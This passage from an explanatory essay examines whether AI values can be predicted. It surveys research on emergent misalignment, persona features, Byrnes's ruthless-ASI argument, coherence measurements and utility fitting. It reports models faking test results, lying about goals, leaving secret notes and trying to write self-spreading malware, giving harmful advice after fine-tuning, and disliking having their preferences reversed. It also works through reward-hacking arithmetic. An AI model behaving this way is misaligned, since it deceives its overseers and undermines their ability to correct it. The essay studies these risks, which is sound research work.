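Both scales run from 1 to 5, and higher scores are darker. Strengthening the features found by label made the model describe itself as darker but didn't make its choices darker. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would have been wrong about how the model would answer the other questions. Those questions also only asked what the model would do, so a darker score on them doesn't establish that it would behave worse when it had something real to gain.

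Berg and Lulla report an effect size of d = 10.62 for the rise from 1.38 to 2.15, a change of about three quarters of a point. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large. The figure is so high because d measures a difference relative to the spread of the scores, and five runs of the same model gave almost identical answers. It therefore can't be compared with effects in groups of people, who differ much more from one another.

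The steered model became more exploitative and callous, but it was no more willing to deceive people. Berg and Lulla suggest that separate mechanisms may produce exploitation and deception in this model. That would be an important difference from the usual image of a psychopath, but their deception task may not have been sensitive enough, since even telling the model to play a Machiavellian character didn't change its answers. Weakening the dark features instead of strengthening them also made the model endorse harm more often in dilemmas with no good reason for it, in 40 percent of cases compared with 20 percent for the unchanged model. Some of the changes may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from making it more or less psychopathic.

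These studies show that language models have learned which traits go together in people, and that a small push towards one trait can bring out others. They don't show that a model with a high score lacks empathy as a psychopath does, or that a model with a low score is safe. They also provide little evidence about AIs with arbitrary values, because a model that imitates a human psychopath has learned a recognisable character from human writing, and anyone who knows that character can make some guesses about what the model will do.

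### Where the comparison helps

Psychopaths can probably tell what will hurt someone, and they often know that others consider it wrong, but this doesn't stop them. An AI could also know these things and not care. The comparison is most useful as a reply to the claim that anyone who understands morality will act on it.

The comparison misleads people who use it to predict what an AI will do. Someone who expects a psychopath will look for cruelty, vanity and reckless decisions. An AI that wanted only paperclips might be patient and polite for years, and would have no interest in hurting anyone unless doing so helped it make paperclips. The critics are right that a human psychopath is easier to predict, because he still has most of the usual human wants and fears. To predict an AI equally well, a forecaster would need some other source of information about its values, most obviously how its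 developers trained it.

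## How training limits the range of values

The method developers use to build an AI makes some values much more likely than others, even if nobody has said what the AI's values are. The random-goal model doesn't account for the method, so in that model an AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips is no more likely than one that wants to get rid of them all. That may be a sensible starting point for a forecaster who knows nothing about where the AI came from.

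### What each stage of training rewards

Developers usually train a large language model in three stages. The first is pretraining, which uses an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the word that came next. If p is 0.1, the loss is 2.3, and if p is 0.9, the loss is 0.1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss.

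Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text accurately, whoever wrote it. Learning what nurses and villains want helps the model predict what a nurse will tell a patient or what a villain will say next. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to write like many different characters rather than giving it a single set of values. Nearly all of these characters want things that people want or can imagine wanting.

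Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples, usually requests paired with good answers. The loss is the same, but it is typically calculated only on the words of the answer. The model achieves a low loss by writing like whoever wrote the answers, so it becomes more likely to write as a helpful character than as a villain.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. The model has no example to copy, so it can discover behaviour that nobody showed it, and its scores depend on what the grader notices. Suppose a coding model scores 5 for admitting that it couldn't finish a task. If it fakes the test results instead, it scores 8 when the grader misses the fake and −10 when the grader catches it. If the grader catches one fake in ten, faking scores 6.2 on average,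 so training will encourage it. Admitting failure scores higher on average only if the grader catches more than one fake in six. Even then, a model that dislikes cheating would get the same scores as a model that dislikes being caught, as long as they behaved alike.

People disagree about what advanced AIs will want partly because they disagree about which of these stages will matter most.

### Byrnes's argument for ruthlessness

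Byrnes expects systems that learn from results to prevail. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a post from February 2026, he argues that unless someone invents a way to prevent it, artificial superintelligence (ASI) will lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its ends, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies. He agrees that it would be strange to expect this of an object picked at random, such as a clod of earth. But his argument starts from the fact that ASI, unlike a clod of earth, can do impressive things.

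An AI that chose its actions at random would almost certainly fail to run innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences, without human help. If an AI can do these things, something must explain how it finds actions that work. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, in which developers train the AI to predict what a skilled human would do, and it then does the same. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms mostly produce AIs of this second kind.

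An imitator isn't ruthless by default, because most of the people it imitates aren't. Byrnes believes that today's language models get nearly all their abilities from pretraining, where they learn by imitating human text, so their generally decent behaviour doesn't surprise him. A search algorithm looks for the action that does best on its objective and gives no weight to anything the objective leaves out. Given the objective "it's good if the human is happy", it would make the human's happiness as probable as possible, perhaps by drugging them. "It's bad to lie" would become "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes says that people who built such systems before language models became dominant learned this from experience, and that nobody knows how to prevent it in a very powerful system.

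The last step in the argument is that superintelligence needs this kind of search. Humans invented writing, science and industry over thousands of years with nobody to copy. They could do this because their brains pursue goals and learn from results. Byrnes doubts that a system that mainly imitates could get so far beyond its training text. If he is right, either language models will never become superintelligent and developers will turn to another kind of AI that searches, or somebody will modify language models to search too. He expects the first, but thinks either would lead to ruthlessness.

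Byrnes's argument doesn't assume that goals are drawn at random. It also gives little basis for predicting which goals an AI will have, because "ruthless" describes how an agent pursues its objective. If Byrnes is right, a superintelligence won't hold back for people's sake, but we still don't know whether it will want money, mathematical proofs or paperclips.

### Objections to Byrnes

Humans are a counterexample, as a reader pointed out in the comments on the post. They pursue goals well enough to have built a civilisation, and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes replied that evolution gave humans social instincts, and that AI developers haven't worked out how to build anything equivalent into a powerful planner. He thinks a solution probably exists, but he can't rule out that making a kind human requires a human body and a childhood among other people. His reply concedes that searching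 for good outcomes doesn't by itself make an agent ruthless, so his prediction depends on developers failing to find an equivalent to those instincts.

Another reader doubted the distinction between imitation and search. Since humans invent things, a perfect imitator of humans would too, and it might also copy their social instincts. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To produce new sciences, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, he thinks, their errors would accumulate until the whole system produced nonsense. They would have to judge ideas by results, and after centuries of this, the influence of the original human text would have faded.

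The reader suggested that the models might manage by taking careful notes. Byrnes compared this to asking a long line of competent adults who have never seen linear algebra to invent it, with each working for an hour and leaving notes for the next. He thinks nobody could absorb the ideas and add to them in an hour, however good the notes were.

A more optimistic participant thought it more than 50 percent likely that developers could keep such AIs nice by training them for good character throughout. An AI might check what it learns against the values it already has, as people do when they interpret new experiences. Byrnes replied that whatever keeps the learning on course will amount to an objective, and that with enough learning the AI will come to maximise it ruthlessly. But judging ideas by results needn't mean judging everything by results. A chemist can use experiments to choose between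 theories without using them to decide how to treat her colleagues. Nobody knows whether an AI could maintain that separation over centuries of learning, because nobody has built such a system.

The same discussion included an argument that selection could produce AIs that sincerely care about people. People avoid those who only pretend to care about them, which may be part of the reason humans evolved to care sincerely. Developers could put similar pressure on AIs, and they have better tools, since they can inspect an AI's workings and rerun the same situation many times. Byrnes replied that a clever ruthless AI could copy any strategy that works for a kind one. He doesn't think pretending would take much effort either, because people easily switch between talking about a television character and talking about the actor. If inspection revealed that an AI was scheming, training a new one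 in the same way would give the same result, and training it to pass inspection would teach it to hide its thoughts.

His argument about copying depends on the AI being able to tell when nobody is watching. If it sometimes misjudges this and the penalty for being caught is large, it may do worse than an AI that never considers cheating, as in the example of the faked tests. So training could favour sincerity, but only while overseers are hard to fool.

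Byrnes also described evidence that would count against his view. If a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning and still got an AI that wasn't ruthless, he said he would "definitely" be confused.

### A tangle of alien drives

Yudkowsky reaches an equally bleak conclusion without expecting AIs to have a single clear objective. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares claim that training gives AIs a mixture of strange drives that usually, but not always, lead to helpful behaviour. They expect these drives to stop leading to helpful behaviour when circumstances change, much as human desires led less reliably to reproduction after people invented contraception. A superintelligence would then have the power to make the world fit its drives,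 and nothing that humans value would be left.

An AI that wants to help and an AI with odd drives that usually make it helpful will act alike in ordinary conversations, so Yudkowsky and Soares look at unusual ones. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, left secret notes for itself and tried to write self-spreading malware, though Anthropic said the released version behaved roughly like other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked tests on difficult coding problems, and one user found that it apologised when caught and then did it again. ChatGPT encouraged some users' delusions, although language models readily say, when asked in general terms, that this is harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on a model's friendly answers about itself, because developers trained it to give them.

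These cases show that training produced something other than a simple wish to help, but they are weaker evidence that the models' drives are alien. People also cheat on tests and flatter customers, and reinforcement learning explains both behaviors in models quite well if graders miss some cheating and users like flattery. In a stranger case, a Claude model kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them from threats, though its aim was less strange than its method.

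The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, complains that people often count bad behaviour as evidence that AI is hard to make safe without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. (He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic.) He also thinks comparing AI training to evolution misses an important difference. Evolution couldn't make early humans want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model learns what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" during pretraining, before developers start rewarding it for either. It could understand these concepts without caring about them, but training is more likely to build motives out of concepts the model already has.

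Carlsmith had seen models deceive people and resist shutdown, but usually for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or protecting a value they had been given. He had not yet seen one do so to pursue a bizarre long-term goal. But he finds it plausible that today's models have quite alien motives underneath, and that later ones will too, so he asks whether such an AI could still be safe.

### How human-like do safe motives need to be?

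Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong values could be disastrous in an AI meant to take charge of the future and make it as good as possible. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. This refusal applies to actions, not to long-term outcomes. For example, an AI with a rule against lying would refuse to tell a lie now even if refusing meant it would tell five lies later.

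He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. Suppose 1,000 possible actions count as schmonest. Of these, 999 are honest, and the other is a fraud that is also the most schmonest action. An AI that always picks the most schmonest action will commit the fraud every time. But if an AI only uses schmonesty to rule actions out, and then chooses among the rest for unrelated reasons, it will commit the fraud about once in a thousand choices.

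Carlsmith similarly argues that a program can recognise cats well enough in new photographs even if its concept of a cat differs from ours. Its concept would have to match ours much more closely for it to produce the most catlike image possible.

But an AI's other reasons may favor the fraud. If it is also trying to make money, and the fraud is the most profitable of the 1,000 actions, it will choose the fraud every time. Carlsmith regards this as one of the main difficulties with his approach, since a determined planner that finds one route to power blocked will look for the nearest open one. Making the rule stricter also has a drawback. An AI that gave infinite weight to honesty might become so obsessed with avoiding the slightest chance of a lie that it would be useless, while an AI that gave honesty too little weight would lie if the gain were large enough.

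Carlsmith also worries that AIs will fake good behaviour during training, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligences with alien motives. He hopes for AIs of moderate ability that have few chances to seize power and can help people find a better method. Both sides agree that training won't give an AI perfect values, but they disagree about whether a slightly wrong restraint fails as badly as a slightly wrong goal. Carlsmith points out that nobody has made a detailed argument that it does.

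### Emergent misalignment

Experiments can test how rewarding one kind of behaviour changes the rest. In the best-known one, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money, and advocated eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

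Betley and colleagues found no such effect in models they had fine-tuned on secure code, so training on code was not enough to cause it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the often-quoted 20 percent rate of harmful answers comes from eight questions chosen afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent. That is alarming for a model that learned only to write insecure code, but the model still gave no harmful answer most of the time.

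Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o and then tried to reproduce it in twelve open models, training each twice from different random starting points. Only two, both among the largest, became misaligned both times. One of these was DeepSeek-V3.1. Asked to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who had betrayed its trust, it wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it wrote about tracking the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life. Harmful behaviour usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven training runs that produced it, developers could have avoided it by stopping early, when the model had already learned at least 90 percent of the coding task.

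Smaller models are not immune, however. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four of them on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and produced the effect every time. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on good advice in the same fields. These are the rates of harmful answers to unrelated questions after the medical training:

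| Model | After harmful advice | After good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.7% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 0% |

The absolute rates are probably higher than is typical, because they come from the same eight hand-picked questions that gave Betley and colleagues their figure of 20 percent. The difference between the columns is more informative, since only the quality of the advice varied.

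### The persona explanation

Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice can make it more likely to praise tyranny. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) suggests that this happens because a model learns many characters, or personas, during pretraining, including nasty ones. When developers fine-tune the model on bad answers, one way for it to predict those answers better is to write more like a nasty character. Such a character also behaves badly in other ways, such as praising tyranny, so the model picks up those behaviours too.

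A simplified calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model starts with a 99 percent weight on a helpful expert and 1 percent on a malicious one. The helpful expert writes flawed code without a warning 2 percent of the time, and the malicious one does so 80 percent of the time. After one piece of flawed code, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the malicious expert to 29 percent, and after two it is 94 percent. Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation. A well-meaning but careless programmer would also write flawed code, which may be one reason these models still give harmless answers to most questions.

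Wang and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including law, mathematics and car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money fast, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a written example, so they think the training probably drew on something already in the model. Some of these models described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

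The researchers looked for such personas directly by using a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They named the feature that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other important features were related to sarcasm.

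The change was also easy to undo. Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment caused by insecure code, and a similar amount of good health advice worked almost as well. This makes sense if the insecure code had only made one familiar character more prominent than another, but it would be surprising if it had replaced the model's values with a new and stable set.

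To find the likely origins of features like these, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents, as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data, for the text that activated the features most. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these human-written documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Training on stories about villains therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause misalignment, and either the question-and-answer format or the language model's writing style must also matter.

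Earlier training also affects where the damage appears. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a set of questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

As alternatives to the persona explanation, some researchers emphasise the intentions that the training examples imply, and others emphasise the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues note that each explanation is based on different models and data, so nobody can yet say which is best.

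### Arbitrary values or a recognisable type?

The models in these experiments behaved like villains from films and internet forums. Wang and colleagues describe the toxic persona's style as that of a comically evil character. An AI with randomly chosen values might instead have wanted to count sand, turn everything blue or make as many paperclips as possible.

Misaligned models can resemble different kinds of character, not only psychopaths. Vetter and colleagues found that strengthening each of three features in Gemma 2 produced a different character: a megalomaniac who demanded worship, a moraliser about the roles of men and women, and a political agitator. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models, fine-tuned on thirteen datasets, for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment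 often misbehaved in very different ways. So a forecaster who learns that a model is misaligned still has to find out which kind of character it resembles.

The experiments may also make the models look more human than they are. The graders looked for familiar kinds of harm, such as violence and illegal advice, and would have missed a strange but harmless new preference. Vetter and colleagues chose features to test partly because their labels mentioned things like manipulation and mockery, so it would be easy to overlook a drive that nobody has a word for.

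A few sentences about ruling the world aren't enough to establish that a model has that as a final goal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a friendly chatbot to a model playing a grizzled sea captain, which doesn't become a sea captain by playing one. The same caution applies to a model that talks like a tyrant.

### What happens to the random-goal model

Gallow's version of the random-goal model treats an agent's desires as unrelated to one another. That seems wrong for language models. If one has learned to give harmful medical advice, we should think it more likely to recommend crimes or express contempt for humanity.

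After training, a set of values and its opposite are also no longer equally likely, since the models trained on good advice almost never gave harmful answers. But the opposite of a helpful assistant may be much easier to produce than a paperclip maximiser, because models learn from human writing, which contains so many villains.

A forecaster who knows how developers trained an AI can therefore predict its behavior better than one who treats its goals as random. In the earlier example of the two doors, an agent with random goals takes the second door with probability 3/4. Suppose the first door leads to shutdown, and the forecaster is 90 percent sure that training has produced an AI that accepts shutdown when told to. If the forecaster treats the AI's goals as random in the remaining 10 percent of cases, the probability that it takes the second door falls to 0.1 × 3/4, or 7.5 percent. If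 the forecaster is instead 90 percent sure that training has produced an AI that will do anything to finish a long project behind the second door, the probability rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 3/4, or 97.5 percent.

These forecasts differ mostly because of what the forecaster believes about the training. The random-goal model is still useful for the remaining 10 percent, where the forecaster has no idea what the AI wants, but even there the AI's goals may not be random. If Byrnes is right about reinforcement learning, the goals that training leaves behind by accident will tend to be ones that rewarded ruthless planning.

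## How consistently current models behave

Even a forecaster who knew what values training had given an AI would need to know how reliably it acts on them. The AI might treat honesty as important on one attempt and ignore it on the next, or begin a plan and lose track of it. Researchers have started to measure this, but they use "coherent" to mean different things, so some results that seem to conflict come from measuring different qualities.

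### A survey of hot messes

In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned the assumption that a superintelligent AI would single-mindedly pursue one goal. Humans are more intelligent than other animals, but he thought they were also a "hot mess" of conflicting and self-defeating behaviour. He tested the idea with a small survey, which Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Four volunteers listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five raters ranked them by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, which the instructions explained partly as how well a single fixed utility function could account for an entity's behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the raters his hypothesis.

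In every category, the more intelligent one group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the other group tended to judge it. This is weak evidence about AI, since it consists of eleven people's impressions. The raters also disagreed widely about coherence, though they mostly agreed about intelligence. And an intelligent animal may look less coherent only because people find its plans harder to follow.

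A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post from February 2026, argued that the raters may still have noticed something real. In the commenter's example, Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, because its parts work together less well, but it can do far more. The commenter suggested calling how well the parts work together "relative coherence", and the ability to bring many things together for a task "absolute coherence". A company with 100 units of ability that wastes half of them still gets more done than a company with 10 units that wastes none. So an AI could be messier than a person by the survey's standard and still be much better at achieving its goals.

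### Measuring error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the raters' impressions with a measurement. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much its results differ from that average. Then

error = bias² + variance,

and

error-incoherence = variance / error,

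with the variance and the error each added up over all the questions. A score of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time. A score of 1 means that its average result is correct and all its error comes from variation between attempts. The idea is that an AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal will have a large bias, while one that blunders at random will have a large variance.

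For example, suppose a model has to write a program, and two automatic tests check the result. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If the model passes a test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p). Here are the averages over the two tests for four imaginary models:

| Chance of passing each test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
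|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0% and 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The models in the top two rows fail equally often, but only one of them always fails in the same way. The measure is meant to detect this difference.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. These were leading systems in the summer of 2025, but developers have since released much more capable ones. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs to fix, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The researchers also trained small networks on an artificial task.

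### The effect of longer reasoning

In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning the models did or the number of actions they took. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. (The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset.)

Models reason for longer about hard questions, so the pattern might only mean that hard questions make them more erratic. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. But a model may also reason for longer on the attempts where it happens to be confused, in which case the confusion causes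 the longer reasoning rather than the other way around.

Two other results fit this reading. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget improved their performance, and error-incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers from o4-mini also lowered error-incoherence, because it reduced the variance without changing the bias. For example, if the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, error-incoherence is 0.8. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.04 and error-incoherence to 0.5. An agent that acts in the world can rarely do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

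### The effect of size

The results on model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues sorted general knowledge questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On the easiest questions, larger models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though the rise was noisy. Larger models were more accurate in every group, even where a greater share of their error came from variance.

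The artificial task gave a clearer result. The researchers trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

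*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disputes what this means for AI safety. It argues that the smallest networks had a large bias because they lacked the ability to follow the procedure, not because they were pursuing something else. It also points out that in most experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

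### A coherent rock

The main criticism in the post is of the word "incoherence". A model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would hardly ever make a mistake, but it would count as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error would come from variance. The third row of the table is a case like this. A high incoherence score therefore doesn't make a system safe. A rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, is perfectly coherent by this measure, so a low score is no sign that a system has goals.

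One of the paper's authors replied, agreeing with some of these points. The author said that calling the quality "coherence" had caused confusion, and that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more exact. They had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether its errors within a single attempt fit together. The author also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

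The original abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called its measure "incoherence", which the revised paper changed to "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues say that their finding about long tasks is the most robust and that the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence is inconsistent. They still see the results as some evidence that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. Their example of such an accident is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

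That inference is shaky because the measure compares separate attempts. Suppose a model does its job properly on nine attempts out of ten and carefully sabotages it on the tenth. Its error-incoherence is 0.9, although the sabotage is as purposeful as the honest work. The measure also needs a known correct answer, so it is hard to apply to hidden goals. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their tasks had no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that such a mismatch, where it exists, would come to account for most of the error as models improved.

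They suggest, correctly, that variance grows over a long task unless something corrects it, but the squared bias from a steady drift in the wrong direction grows faster. Suppose each step adds a random error with a variance of 1 and a drift of 0.1 towards the wrong goal. After 10 steps, the variance is 10 and the squared bias is 1, so error-incoherence is 0.91. After 10,000 steps, the variance is 10,000 and the squared bias is 1,000,000, so error-incoherence is about 0.01. A slightly wrong goal could go unnoticed in short tests and still cause nearly all the error in a long project. The experiments found no sign of such a drift, but they used tasks in which nobody had reason to expect one.

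Hägele and colleagues also argue that a language model is by nature a dynamical system, which moves from one state to the next according to a rule, and that hardly any such systems optimise a fixed goal. The LessWrong post includes a reply by the language model Claude Opus 4.5: hardly any dynamical systems produce grammatical English either, but language models do because developers train them to. Developers are also working hard to train them to finish long, difficult tasks.

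### Fitting a utility function to a language model

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the preferences a model states can be placed on a single scale, which is the kind of consistency that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about.

They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two of these at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

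They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these frequencies. In their method, the utility of an outcome x varies from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the best over the middle one 84 percent of the time, the middle over the worst 84 percent of the time, and the best over the worst 98 percent of the time. If it usually chose the worst over the best instead, no set of means would fit all three results.

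Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on comparisons they had held back, and the predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveller, also became rarer. If choices were random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1 percent did. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. Some of this improvement may come from better comprehension, since a model that doesn't understand the descriptions can't rank them consistently.

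The preferences had some influence on answers to open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. More capable models also had more similar utilities to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues think may come from their overlapping training data. If each AI's goals were random, two AIs' utilities would be unrelated.

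Some of the models' preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their preferences had been reversed. The researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes, but it is what one would expect from an argument for goal preservation.

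A model can do well on these tests and still reverse its preferences as time passes. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and other amounts later, and found that it discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to. Suppose an agent discounts this way, dividing any sum by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 in two months, which it values at about $958. If both payments are a year further off, it values them at about $455 and $479, so it prefers to wait for the larger one. When the year is up, it will change its mind, much as Parfit's man does when Tuesday arrives, and take the $1,000.

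### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues ask each question with the options in both orders and average the answers, which removes one kind of inconsistency before the analysis begins. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time and so appear indifferent. Averaging is reasonable for finding out what a model prefers overall, but it can hide how much the answers depend on how the question is asked.

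In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and varied only the presentation, such as whether the answers ran from "not at all important" to "very important" or the reverse. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys. In another experiment, models compared job applicants' cover letters, and their ratings could change depending on whether they had to give their reasons first.

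Khan and colleagues also repeated Mazeika and colleagues' comparison of lives from different countries. When they forced GPT-4o to favour one country or the other, it ranked the countries unequally, as it had in the earlier study. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair. They concluded that answers like these largely result from the format and may not reveal stable preferences inside the model.

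This is a strong objection to reading the forced choices as deep convictions. Someone who has to pick between two identical cups of tea may always pick the one on the left. But the objection doesn't fully explain the exchange rates. Even without a neutral option, a model that valued all lives equally could simply save nine Americans over one Japanese person. Khan and colleagues also calculated their scores differently from Mazeika and colleagues. The safest conclusion is that GPT-4o had a bias that appeared in one format and not in another, and a forecaster would need to know which format was closer to the decisions the model would really face.

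Forced choices also make preferences look complete, because an agent with one of Thornley's preferential gaps still has to answer "A" or "B". Even if it could answer "no preference", that answer wouldn't distinguish a gap from indifference.

### Tests on newer models

Models from 2026 still give answers that no single utility function can fit, at least when the answers are amounts of money. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a customer to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and asked what the customer would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model estimates that the customer would pay up to $200 for a room listed at $150, and up to $260 for a better room listed at $180. The better room is then the better deal by $30. To be consistent, the model should also answer $30 when asked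 how much the better room's price could rise before the customer stopped preferring it.

The models often gave a different figure. Even with the best-fitting set of values, the typical remaining error was between 2 and 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and between 19 and 45 percent for hotels. In 2 to 12.5 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, a model's answers to the two ways of asking clearly favoured opposite options. These are a model's judgements about someone else, so they don't measure its own preferences. Ford and colleagues didn't test people, who may be just as inconsistent.

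Models seem to have learned some human inconsistencies. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose between ordinary and premium products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium one when the situation suggested pleasure as when it suggested practicality. This can be sensible, since a special treat is a good reason to buy something better. But the models, like people, also chose the premium product more often when paying with a gift card than from a bank account, which is harder to justify.

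For forecasting, it matters more whether stated preferences affect anything else a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the procedure from *Utility Engineering* with seven models. The fitted utilities predicted about 94 percent of the choices not used to fit them, so by that standard the preferences were very consistent.

They then gave each model writing tasks, including essays and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was judged the best. The model did each task twice, once for an outcome it had ranked high and once for one it had ranked low. Other language models compared the two pieces of work without being told which outcome each was for. If the preferences motivated the models, the work done for a preferred outcome should have been better.

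| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the work in the first condition |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

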